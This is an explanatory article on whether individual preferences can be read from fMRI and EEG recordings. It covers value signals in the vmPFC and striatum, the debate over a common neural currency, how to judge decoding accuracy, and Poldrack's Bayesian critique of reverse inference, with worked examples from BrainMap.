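# Decoding Individual Preferences from Brain Activity and the Limits of Reverse Inference

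## What it means to read a preference from a brain recording

Decoding a preference from brain activity means working out, from a recording of someone's brain, which of several options that person values most. Researchers in neuroeconomics, a field that combines economics with the study of the brain, have tried this since the 2000s with snacks, DVDs, lotteries and much else. Neuromarketing companies sell similar readings to advertisers and manufacturers. Most of this work records brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or electroencephalography (EEG).

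A preference here means a person's ranking of options by how much they value them. Economists have traditionally held that knowing what a person would choose is enough to know their preference, and *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) uses the word in that sense. Others hold that a choice is only evidence of a preference, and sometimes poor evidence, as when someone is tired or misinformed. In most experiments, researchers do not need to settle this disagreement, because they score their predictions against choices or ratings. It matters a good deal, however, when someone claims that brain activity is a better guide to what a person wants than the person's behaviour.

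### Two snacks

Suppose a volunteer looks at pictures of a chocolate bar and then a bag of pretzels while a machine records her brain activity. She says nothing and presses no button. A researcher must then determine from the recording alone which snack she prefers.

Smith and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with 100 snacks, and deliberately didn't tell volunteers about the choices until after the scan. If a volunteer is already deciding during the scan, the recording picks up the decision itself, and the researcher could learn as much by waiting a second to see which button she presses. Smith and colleagues note that some economists see little value in predicting choices from brain activity when anyone can observe the choices directly. Predicting choices from a scan taken when the volunteer doesn't expect to make any is harder, but more useful if it works.

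Researchers have to infer a preference from the signals in a brain recording, and they commonly do this in one of two ways. The first, called reverse inference, relies on earlier studies in which a brain region was more active when people saw things they valued. Researchers then infer liking from activity in that region. The second is to train a statistical model, called a decoder, on a volunteer's choices and the brain activity that accompanied them. Researchers then use the decoder to predict from brain activity whether the volunteer prefers, for example, chocolate or pretzels.

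### What fMRI records

An fMRI scanner detects the firing of nerve cells only indirectly, through a change in the blood. When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, the vessels around them deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the patch uses up. Haemoglobin has slightly different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and the scanner, which is a very strong magnet, detects the difference. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

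The blood-flow signal is slow. It peaks about six seconds after the neurons respond, then falls, often dipping below its starting level before returning to it. Smith and colleagues report that traces can last up to 24 seconds. If a picture of pretzels follows too soon after one of chocolate, the two responses overlap. To reduce this overlap, they showed volunteers each picture for 2.75 seconds, followed by a blank screen with a small cross for 8.25 seconds.

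The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number per voxel in each snapshot. In the snack experiment, the voxels were 3 millimetres on each side, and the scanner took a snapshot of the whole brain every 2.75 seconds. A single voxel can represent about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. Each volunteer had roughly 45,000 voxels of grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the cell bodies. The researcher therefore has a list of about 45,000 numbers for the chocolate bar and another for the pretzels. Most of the variation in those numbers comes from things unrelated to preference, such as the colour of the wrapper, a memory, a breath or a twitch of the head.

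To detect a faint response amid the noise, researchers show the same thing repeatedly and average the recordings. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving it takes four times as many. Showing 100 snacks three times each, at eleven seconds per showing, takes 55 minutes in the scanner, before breaks. Keeping still for that long is difficult. Smith and colleagues scanned 35 people and excluded eight from the analysis for moving their heads more than 2 millimetres, despite a $10 bonus for staying still.

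The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis recorded brain activity in monkeys with electrodes and a scanner at the same time. In his review *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (2012), he concludes that the BOLD signal reflects the input to a region and the processing inside it more than the output the region sends on, so equating a stronger signal with "more neural activity" is too simple. In the most telling cases, the cells stopped firing altogether while the blood response continued undiminished. He adds that fMRI may confuse excitation with inhibition, and that the size of the signal can't be used to accurately compare regions, or tasks within one region. He thinks better scanners are unlikely to solve these problems because they result from how brain circuits are built.

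Epp and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal. They reported that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, the signal rose while oxygen use fell, or the reverse. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of the mismatch to noise in the estimates of oxygen use. One of its peer reviewers accepted that the 40% figure was a statistical artefact but objected to part of the argument. For 77.2% of voxels, the reanalysis found no significant change in oxygen use, which could mean that nothing changed or that the data were too weak to show it. The 40% figure therefore looks doubtful, but these results don't establish that the BOLD signal reliably tracks oxygen use.

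How much this matters depends on how researchers infer preference from the signal. If they treat a stronger signal as higher value, a rise in the signal has to mean roughly the same thing each time. A decoder only needs the chocolate bar to affect the signal tomorrow as it did today, whatever the physiology behind it.

### What EEG records

EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that arise when many neurons near the surface of the brain receive input at the same moment. It follows events to the millisecond, so unlike fMRI, it can separate the volunteer's first glance at the pretzels from what they think of them half a second later. The equipment is also far cheaper than an fMRI scanner, and people can wear it sitting up.

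Researchers mostly use the recording in two ways. One is to cut out the stretch of signal after each appearance of a picture, line the stretches up at the moment it appeared, and average them. Averaging tends to cancel activity with no fixed relation to the picture, leaving a characteristic wave called the event-related potential. Researchers base claims about attention or value on the wave's peaks and troughs and their timing. The other way is to split the signal into frequency bands, such as the alpha band (roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second), and measure the strength of each.

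EEG's main weakness is in locating brain activity. The skull blurs the electrical field, so even a dense cap of electrodes resolves position only to about a centimetre, and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same pattern on the scalp. EEG is also poor at picking up activity in deep structures, which is a problem for studying preference because the nucleus accumbens, one of the regions researchers most often connect with reward, lies deep in the brain.

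### Four things a study may predict

Reports of this work often describe a study as predicting "preference" or "what consumers want" when it predicted something more specific. There are four usual targets, and success in predicting one does not imply success in predicting the others.

A rating is the easiest to collect. The volunteer says how much she likes pretzels, perhaps on a scale from −3 to 3, and nothing follows from her answer. A hypothetical choice asks which snack she would take if someone offered her both, again with nothing at stake. Both are stated valuations, and people's answers to hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay and to lean towards options that look virtuous. (The apple does well in questionnaires.)

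In a real choice, a volunteer gets what she picks. An experimenter can offer fifty such choices without handing over fifty snacks by telling her that one choice, drawn at random, will count. Because any choice might be drawn, she has a reason to treat each one as real. Smith and colleagues used this method and required their volunteers to eat at least three spoonfuls of whatever food the draw produced.

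Researchers also try to predict market behaviour by recording a few dozen people and forecasting what thousands of others will buy. The forecast can succeed even if the recordings don't show whether our volunteer prefers chocolate, because averaging over people removes much of the noise that spoils predictions about any one of them. The number of products limits the evidence, however many people are scanned. If thirty volunteers watch ten advertisements, there are still only ten sales figures to predict.

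### Willingness to pay, and how to get an honest answer

A choice between two snacks shows only which one a volunteer prefers. To learn how much she values each, economists try to measure her willingness to pay, the highest price at which she would buy it. If they simply ask her, she has little reason to answer carefully. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, she has a reason to bid less than the snack is worth to her, because she pays less if she still wins.

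The standard remedy is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The volunteer receives some spending money and states a bid for the pretzels. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her bid, she buys the pretzels at that price. Otherwise, she keeps her money.

Suppose the pretzels are worth $2 to her. If she bids $3 and the price drawn is $2.50, she pays $2.50 and loses 50 cents. If she bids $1 and the price drawn is $1.50, she misses a purchase that would have left her 50 cents better off. A bid of $2 avoids both mistakes at every possible price, because her bid determines whether she buys but has no effect on what she pays. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when telling the truth is in the respondent's interest, as it is here and in the random draw among choices. The procedure works only to the extent that people understand the rule and believe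 the experimenter will follow it. The resulting price is also not a pure measure of liking, since it depends on how hungry she is and how much money she has.

### What an accuracy figure is worth

With 45,000 numbers per snack and only fifty choices to explain, a researcher can always find some combination of voxels that "predicts" all fifty. This is called overfitting, because the model fits chance patterns in one data set. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of methods in developmental research, describes a demonstration in which a researcher generated 100 cases of 51 unrelated random variables and used fifty of them to predict the last. The fitted model's R², the share of variation in the outcome that the predictors explain, was 0.60, although the true value was zero.

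Researchers guard against overfitting with out-of-sample prediction. They set some cases aside, fit the model to the rest, and score it only on the cases they set aside. Smith and colleagues held out two pairs of snacks at a time, fitted their model to the other 48, and predicted the missing two, repeating this until they had held out every pair.

The strength of a test depends on what is new in it. Repeat showings of a familiar snack are a weak test, because the model may only be matching the brain's response to that chocolate bar with the volunteer's earlier choice of it. It would then be identifying the snack without detecting its value to her. Testing on snacks that were not in the training data rules this out. Testing on new people is a further step, and *Prediction complements explanation in understanding the developing brain* reserves the word "prediction" for models applied to individuals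 who were not in the training data. By that standard, a decoder fitted to our volunteer and tested on her other choices would not count as prediction, however accurate it was.

How much a score of 70% on unseen cases means depends on what score is possible without brain data. When the choice is between two snacks, random guessing scores 50% on average, so 70% is an improvement. But if the task is to predict whether people will buy a product, and they turn down 70% of products, a program that always answers "no" also scores 70%. Smaller imbalances matter too. The volunteers in the snack study chose the item on the left 53% of the time, and the researchers had to recode their data so that this bias couldn't raise any model's score. Luck can also raise a score. Over fifty choices between two options, random guessing gets thirty or more right about one time in ten.

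Predicting choices better than chance is still a low bar, because the practical alternative to a brain scan is to ask the person. If the volunteer's own rating of the two snacks, which takes seconds, predicts her choice better than an hour of scanning does, the scan has shown that the brain contains information about preference, which was expected, but has given no practical reason to look there. A better test is whether adding the brain data to the rating improves accuracy. Smith and colleagues state that they did not test this. Popularity is another simple basis for comparison, because if most people take the chocolate, a guess of "chocolate" will often be right about a stranger.

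The percentage of correct answers also doesn't show how sure the model was. An economist may need to know whether the volunteer will take the pretzels with a probability of 60% or 90%, but scoring only hits and misses treats both as the same prediction. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur: of the choices to which it gives 70%, about 70% should come out that way. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that answers "50%" to every randomly ordered pair is perfectly calibrated but useless. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, therefore recommend reporting several measures of accuracy together. They also advise against prediction analyses on fewer than several hundred observations. Their subject is psychiatry, but fifty snack choices from one person fall well short of that number.

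### Questions to put to a claim

A reader can ask the following questions about a claim to have read someone's preference from their brain. They are listed roughly in the order a researcher would have to settle them.

1. Which signal did the researchers use, and does it follow value or only something that tends to accompany value, such as attention?
2. If the claim rests on activity in one region, how often is that region active when no preference is involved?
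3. If it rests on a decoder, what did the researchers train it on, and did they keep the test cases out of every step?
4. Did the model predict real choices, and did it beat the person's own rating as well as chance?
5. If the recording was EEG or something cheaper still, such as the size of the pupil, does the result pass the same tests?
6. Would the same person give the same reading next week, and were there enough people and repetitions to tell?
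7. Do the brain data improve on what people say they would pay, once a statistician has corrected for the usual exaggeration?
8. If the forecast concerns a market, how many products or advertisements stand behind it?
9. If a company makes the claim, has anyone outside the company been able to check it?
10. Where the reading and the person's choice disagree, what reason is there to believe the reading?

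## Choosing the signal: does the brain carry a single measure of value?

A person can choose between a chocolate bar and a bag of pretzels, but also between the chocolate and $2, or the chocolate and not having to walk to the shop. Many neuroeconomists think the brain compares such different options by assigning each a value on a single scale, and that people choose the option with the highest value. They call this the common-currency hypothesis. If it is correct, and if a scanner can detect these values, they are the obvious signal to record when trying to find out what someone prefers.

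The search has concentrated on two regions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eye sockets. In studies of people, researchers often use the two names for much the same area. The ventral striatum lies deeper and includes the nucleus accumbens. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) drew on the pooled results of many studies (a meta-analysis) to argue that part of the vmPFC and OFC is the main area with a common scale for value. They also suggested that this offers a tool for measuring preferences, a much stronger claim than saying the area responds to things people like.

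### How researchers find a value signal

Researchers cannot hold a brain signal up against value itself, so they start from behaviour. They need a number for how much each volunteer values each item, and Rangel and Clithero (2014), in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, describe the usual ways to get one. A researcher can ask for a rating, run an incentive-compatible auction, or work backwards from the volunteer's choices. Working backwards requires an assumption about how value leads to choice, typically the logistic model:

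P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

V is the item's value relative to getting nothing, and P(yes) is the probability that the volunteer accepts it. If she is indifferent, V is 0 and she accepts half the time. At a V of 1 she accepts about 73% of the time, and at 2 about 88%. So if she accepts pretzels about 73% of the time, the researcher assigns them a value of 1.

The next step is a regression, which a computer runs separately for each voxel:

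BOLD signal = a + b × (response to any picture) + c × (response to a picture, scaled by its value) + noise

The computer delays and smooths the predicted responses to match the slow change in blood flow. If c is reliably above zero across volunteers, the signal in that voxel rises more for items they value more. Rangel and Clithero warn that many fMRI studies can miss a real signal because they assume valuation takes equally long for every item, when people take longer over less valuable ones.

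### From snacks to trinkets

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2007) scanned hungry people while they placed real bids for the right to eat snacks after the experiment. On some trials people chose their own bids, and on others they were shown what to bid. The forced bids controlled for responses that don't depend on working out what a snack is worth, such as a hungry person's mouth watering at the sight of chocolate. Activity rose with people's bids in the medial OFC and in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further up and to the side of the frontal lobe. The researchers found no such signal in the ventral striatum.

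Everything on sale in that experiment was food, so the signal could have been specific to food. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, Chib and colleagues (2009) had people make real purchasing decisions about snacks, monetary lotteries and trinkets from the Caltech bookstore. The volunteers bid on the items before the scan, then had two seconds in the scanner to choose between the item on the screen and an alternative that stayed the same throughout. Any change in a value signal therefore had to come from the item on the screen. Activity in the same part of vmPFC tracked the value of all three kinds of goods, whether the fixed alternative was food, a trinket or money, which suggests that the volunteers were not simply converting everything into dollars.

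This overlap is weaker evidence for a common currency than it seems, because one group of cells in a voxel could respond to valuable food while a separate group next to them responds to valuable trinkets. To test for this, researchers had thirteen people bid up to €4 on 120 foods, sums of money and trinkets, then trained a decoder to distinguish high bids from low ones using the pattern of activity across voxels. In a region on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, a decoder trained on any one category also worked on the other two. On the underside of the lobe, the pattern in one area worked only for food, and the pattern in another worked only for trinkets. These regions are close together, so a researcher who looks a centimetre or two too low may find a signal that works only for food.

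Pooled results also favour the vmPFC. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis in which activity in several regions tracked value, including the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain. Only vmPFC activity did so for each type of reward taken separately. Pooling protects against chance findings, which are a serious risk when a typical experiment has a couple of dozen volunteers, but not against a flaw that all the experiments share, such as failing to separate value from attention.

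### Value, or something that accompanies it

A chocolate bar may be more valuable than a cracker to our volunteer, but it may also hold her attention for longer, quicken her pulse and make her readier to press a button. Rangel and Clithero cite an experiment in which electrical activity in the neck and jaw muscles followed value during a choice task, so a signal can follow value without representing it. O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, adds that a region may appear to respond to value when it is responding to which item is coming or to the information a picture provides.

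Arousal is the easiest of these to rule out, because disgusting food is arousing too. Activity that follows arousal, or salience more generally, should be high for both delicious and revolting foods and low for dull ones, whereas a value signal should rise steadily from revolting to delicious. Litt and colleagues tested this in 2011 by asking people whether they wanted to eat foods they liked or disliked, then carrying out one of the decisions. According to Rangel and Clithero, vmPFC activity rose steadily with value, activity in regions such as the insula followed salience, and the ventral striatum showed a mixture of the two. Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2010), in *Appetitive and Aversive Goal Values Are Encoded in the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex*, also used both kinds of food and found that activity in the same areas followed value in each case. Salience is therefore a poor explanation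 of the vmPFC signal, although a study that uses only appealing products can't rule it out.

Surprise is harder to separate from value. A prediction error is the difference between what someone expected and what they got, and a chocolate bar that appears after a run of crackers is both valuable and better than expected. Hare and colleagues (2008) separated the two by showing volunteers the result of an unrelated lottery while they decided whether to buy a food. The lottery result changed the prediction error without changing the food's value. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the food's value, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked the prediction error.

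Some other experiments find value signals in the ventral striatum. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* identifies it as the region that tracked the value of both products people buy for pleasure and products they buy for use. Many experiments find no such signals there, however, and Rangel and Clithero call the inconsistency puzzling, since nearly every choice task mixes value with prediction error. The nucleus accumbens is therefore a riskier place to read value than the vmPFC. A volunteer can also anticipate a reward that she does not go on to enjoy, so a strong response before she gets her pretzels does not guarantee that she will like them.

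Attention changes the value signal. Lim and colleagues (2011) told volunteers which of two foods to look at and for how long, and found that vmPFC activity followed the value of the food being looked at minus the value of the other. If chocolate is worth 3 to our volunteer and pretzels 2, the signal is +1 while she looks at the chocolate and −1 while she looks at the pretzels. An fMRI scanner is too slow to separate quick glances, so if she divides her time equally, the two cancel out and the researcher sees no value signal. If she looks longer at the food she is going to choose, the average will favour that food partly because she looked at it more. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, a more recent fMRI study that took gaze into account, gives less support to the model. The researchers expected vmPFC activity to follow the value difference that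 volunteers were sampling at each moment, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Unexpectedly, activity there fell as the accumulated difference grew.

When activity is measured also matters. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 28 people as they decided whether to accept money that came with a painful shock. vmPFC activity tracked the value of an offer while people considered it, then tracked their confidence when they committed to a decision. Confidence is high for clearly bad offers as well as clearly good ones, so a researcher who measures activity at the point of commitment could mistake a confident refusal for strong liking.

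Another possibility is that the vmPFC responds to whatever matters for the task, which in an auction is value. The forced-bid trials fit this explanation quite well, because the value signal depended on people having to decide what to bid. But Lebreton and colleagues (2009) found that activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum matched people's pleasantness ratings of faces, houses and paintings even when they were not choosing between them. The brain can evidently produce a value signal when people aren't asked to judge value, but these experiments don't show that it always does.

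### The price on the label

Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, asked whether the signal depends on the product alone or also on what people believe about it. They gave volunteers wine in the scanner and varied its stated price. A higher stated price made volunteers find the same wine more pleasant and increased activity in their medial OFC. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes such effects of price labels as reproducible but varying in size between samples and kinds of product.

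This is consistent with the region following value. If someone enjoys a wine more because she thinks it is expensive, a signal of her enjoyment should rise. But the reading then depends on what she believes about the wine, and a false price affects it just as a true one does. That may be what a company testing a label wants, but someone who wants to know which wine she would prefer in a blind tasting has to hide the label during the scan.

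### The case against a value signal

Most of the work above assumes that people compute values when they choose, and looks for where in the brain they do it. Hayden and Niv (2021) question this assumption in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. By "value" they mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is available. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but doubt that people normally choose this way.

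Many choices don't seem to require a single measure of value. Someone offered an orange or a car will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has somewhere to go, without calculating what either is worth. For closer decisions, people can use rules of thumb. A person looking for a flat might take the one with the clearly lower rent, and compare sizes only if the rents are similar. One such rule, the priority heuristic, reproduces many well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles without calculating values. When people in laboratory studies choose which information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, which someone adding up the value of each option would not do. Most economists can accept this, since they claim only that people behave as if they maximised value. Neuroeconomists have generally gone further and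 looked for the values in the brain.

Hayden and Niv also argue that nobody can measure value well enough to confirm that a signal carries it. Different methods of eliciting someone's values give different answers, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to propose that people construct preferences when asked instead of retrieving existing ones. Even neurons that matched a monkey's choices perfectly might carry either value or preference, which can also reflect habit or which picture drew the monkey's attention. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a case where value and preference differ, and can't identify one without a measure of value that is independent of behaviour. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem. It makes it hard to find a truer preference underneath a person's choices, because researchers use choices to find the signal.

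They argue that much of the neural evidence fits other explanations equally well. In an early and influential experiment, neurons in monkeys' OFC responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a common currency should provide the values being compared. Some OFC neurons become less active as value rises, and most show no relationship with it. When an experiment uses only three or four rewards, the responses of neurons that merely distinguish between items will sometimes match the order of the items' values by chance.

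Hayden and Niv propose instead that people and animals often learn directly what to do. They become more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could learn to always take the third, so its tendencies towards the four actions would be 0, 0, 1 and 0. A researcher who read those numbers as values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless, although it yields as much juice as the third.

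There is some evidence that people learn this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), people learned which of two options more often brought a reward and, separately, which of two others less often brought a punishment. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair, they tended to choose the one from the punishing pair, presumably because it had been the right answer before. Hayden and Niv say that learning the options' values can't explain this. They allow that value models can explain some other effects of context if the models rescale values to the range on offer.

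They propose a test that would be harder to explain away. If the brain has a common currency, values should add up, so neurons should respond to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together roughly as they do to one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had tried it. Since then, *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) has reported scans of 14 people choosing between money and either single goods or bundles. This is the right kind of data for the test, although fMRI cannot show whether the same neurons respond to the parts and the whole.

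### Replies and newer recordings

There is some good evidence for value signals in the brain. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), replying to an earlier value-free model from Hayden's laboratory, pointed to the many studies that report signals for the value of offered and chosen goods. The most useful of these studies change an item's value without changing the item itself. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the OFC, describes neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A neuron that only identified the juice would not be expected to change its response. This doesn't solve the relativity problem, though, because the monkey's preferences also change once it is full.

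OFC activity may depend on the alternatives because the brain computes an item's own value first, then uses it to obtain the item's value relative to the other option. Rangel and Clithero report that monkeys' OFC appears to contain about as many neurons that track the first kind of value as the second. Recordings from inside the human brain are consistent with this. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes repeatedly reported what snacks were worth to them in an auction. Fast electrical activity at some OFC sites rose with the value of the snack on offer, while activity at other OFC sites also reflected the value of earlier snacks. But activity at many sites outside the OFC also tracked value, so these recordings do not identify a single place where the brain represents it.

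Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, trained a decoder on OFC neurons from two monkeys choosing between rewards of one to five drops of juice. With about 28 neurons per session, it predicted more than 70% of choices on average. It beat chance even when both options offered the same amount of juice, so the neurons evidently carry information about the monkey's choice beyond the amount of juice. Hayden and Niv could accept this result, because the researchers rewarded the decoder for predicting choices, and a signal of relative preference would do that as well as a signal of value.

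Switching a region off is a more direct way to test whether choice depends on it, but the animal results conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the medial OFC in rats and saw no change in how they chose between goods. They had earlier found the same for the lateral OFC. The inactivation did disrupt another task in the same rats, so it was working. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, take such results as a reason to think the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict value among other things. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the ventrolateral OFC and a connected part of the striatum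 for the version of economic choice used in that study. In people, *Economic and social values in the brain* links damage to the vmPFC with indecision and poor economic judgement. This suggests that the region contributes to choice, but does not show that it does so by computing values.

### What a researcher may assume

A researcher who only wants to know whether our volunteer prefers chocolate to pretzels can leave much of this dispute unresolved. The signal has to be reliably stronger for the item she would choose, but it doesn't have to cause the choice or measure snacks and cars on the same scale. On present evidence, the vmPFC is the best place to look for such a signal with fMRI, provided the researcher shows one item at a time and measures activity while the volunteer is considering it, before she commits to an answer.

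The reading can't safely be treated as a fixed measure of how much the volunteer values an item. Much of the activity depends on what else is on offer, so the number for chocolate may change if she has just seen a better snack. A signal twice as large doesn't mean that she values the item twice as much, or that she wants it more than another volunteer whose signal is smaller. Even the direction of the signal can differ between species. *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* (Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues, 2017) reports that vmPFC activity in macaques fell as the value of their choices rose.

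The signal may also be faint or missing in a given experiment. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, which compared people with anorexia nervosa and healthy volunteers, vmPFC activity followed the value of food only weakly. The estimate was 2.39, with a 94% interval that narrowly included zero (−0.05 to 4.83). *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards* reports a vmPFC value signal for cannabis in people who used it almost daily, but none for snacks, even though the volunteers valued the two similarly, at $1.46 for three puffs of cannabis and $1.34 for three snacks. A researcher therefore needs to check, with real choices or bids from the same volunteers, that vmPFC activity follows value in the task being used. Without that check, a flat signal could mean either that a volunteer doesn't value the item or that the scan failed to detect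 the value signal.

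## What activity in one brain region says about preference

In the experiments on the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, researchers started with something they knew about a volunteer, such as her bid for a bag of pretzels, and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. Reading a preference from a scan requires the opposite inference, from the activity to the liking. That inference can fail even if liking something reliably raises activity in a region, because other things may raise it too.

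The best-known criticism of this reasoning is the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in fMRI papers, including his own.

### An invalid argument

Poldrack breaks the reasoning into three steps:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during a certain task.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were thought to be using mental process X.
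3. Therefore, people doing this task were using process X.

Our volunteer's nucleus accumbens is active when she sees the chocolate bar, but this doesn't prove that she finds chocolate rewarding, even though other studies found activity there when people expected a reward. Logicians call the mistake of concluding that it does affirming the consequent. Rain makes a lawn wet, but a wet lawn doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have left the sprinkler on. The argument would be valid only if the nucleus accumbens were never active without an expectation of reward.

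Two of Poldrack's examples concern reward. In one experiment, people playing an economic game could punish partners who had cheated. The upper part of the striatum was active when they did so, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, rats had more activity in the striatum when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding. That conclusion is close to a claim about preference, and it depends on comparing the size of the BOLD signal between two very different situations, which Logothetis warned against.

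The premises of an invalid argument can still be evidence for its conclusion. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, and the evidence is stronger when lawns rarely get wet for other reasons.

### How much the activity adds

Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how far activity should change someone's mind:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

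The vertical bar means "given that". P(process) is the prior, the probability that the process occurred before anyone looks at the scan, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The theorem is easier to use with odds, where a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(activity | process) / P(activity | no process)

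The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor. It is large only if the region is selective, meaning active much more often when the process is occurring than when it is not. If a region is active in 80% of reward tasks and also in 80% of other tasks, its activity gives no evidence of reward processing.

Poldrack estimated a Bayes factor using BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. In September 2005 it held 3,222 experimental comparisons, each a contrast between two conditions such as reading words and looking at shapes. He tested the common inference that activity in Broca's area, which neurologists have long associated with speech, means a person is using language. He counted how many comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the area. The count was 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (a rate of 0.19) and 199 of the other 2,353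 (a rate of 0.085). The Bayes factor is the ratio of these rates, about 2.3.

If someone starts with even odds that a task involves language, activity in the cube raises the odds to 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which evidence is weak if it multiplies the odds by 1 to 3, moderate if by 3 to 10, and strong if by more than 10. The evidence here is therefore weak, even though this is one of the most famous links between a brain region and a mental ability. More than half of the comparisons with activity in the cube (199 of 365) weren't about language.

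A prior of 0.5 is also often too high. As Poldrack points out, researchers usually resort to reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process, so they should start with a lower probability. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability to only 0.20.

A lack of activity in Broca's area is even less informative about whether a volunteer was using language. The cube showed no activity in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, which gives a factor of 0.88 and lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

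The size of the region also affects the strength of the inference. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the factor rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres, the factor fell to 1.7. A small region is more likely to contain cells that do similar things. But the part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so an inference from "activity in Broca's area" will usually be relatively weak. The same is true of "activity in the vmPFC", because researchers apply that name to a large and loosely defined stretch of the frontal lobe.

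### The nucleus accumbens and reward

In 2010, two researchers repeated the calculation for the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity neuromarketers most often treat as a sign of liking. They found activity in and around it in 27 of the 68 BrainMap studies with a reward task (0.40) and in 59 of the 1,283 without one (0.046). The Bayes factor is about 8.6, much higher than the figure for Broca's area and close to strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

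| Observation | Process inferred | Bayes factor | From a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in Broca's area, 4 mm cube | Language | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Activity in Broca's area, 20 mm cube | Language | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Activity in Broca's area, 40 mm cube | Language | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| No activity in Broca's area, 20 mm cube | Language | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
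| Activity in the nucleus accumbens | Reward | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| No activity in the nucleus accumbens | Reward | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The posterior of 0.90 depends heavily on the prior probability that the task involved reward. If that prior were one in ten, accumbens activity would raise the probability only to even odds. Reward tasks were rarer still in the database, and only 27 of the 86 studies with accumbens activity had one. Accumbens activity was also missing from 41 of the 68 reward studies, so its absence is poor evidence that someone is indifferent to what she sees.

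The factor of 9 is probably too high. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers who run a reward study look for activity in the accumbens because they expect to find it there, which inflates the reported rate of activity with reward. Researchers studying grammar have little reason to look there and may not mention activity if they find it, so the reported rate without reward is too low. If the true rates were 0.30 and 0.06, for example, the factor would be 5.

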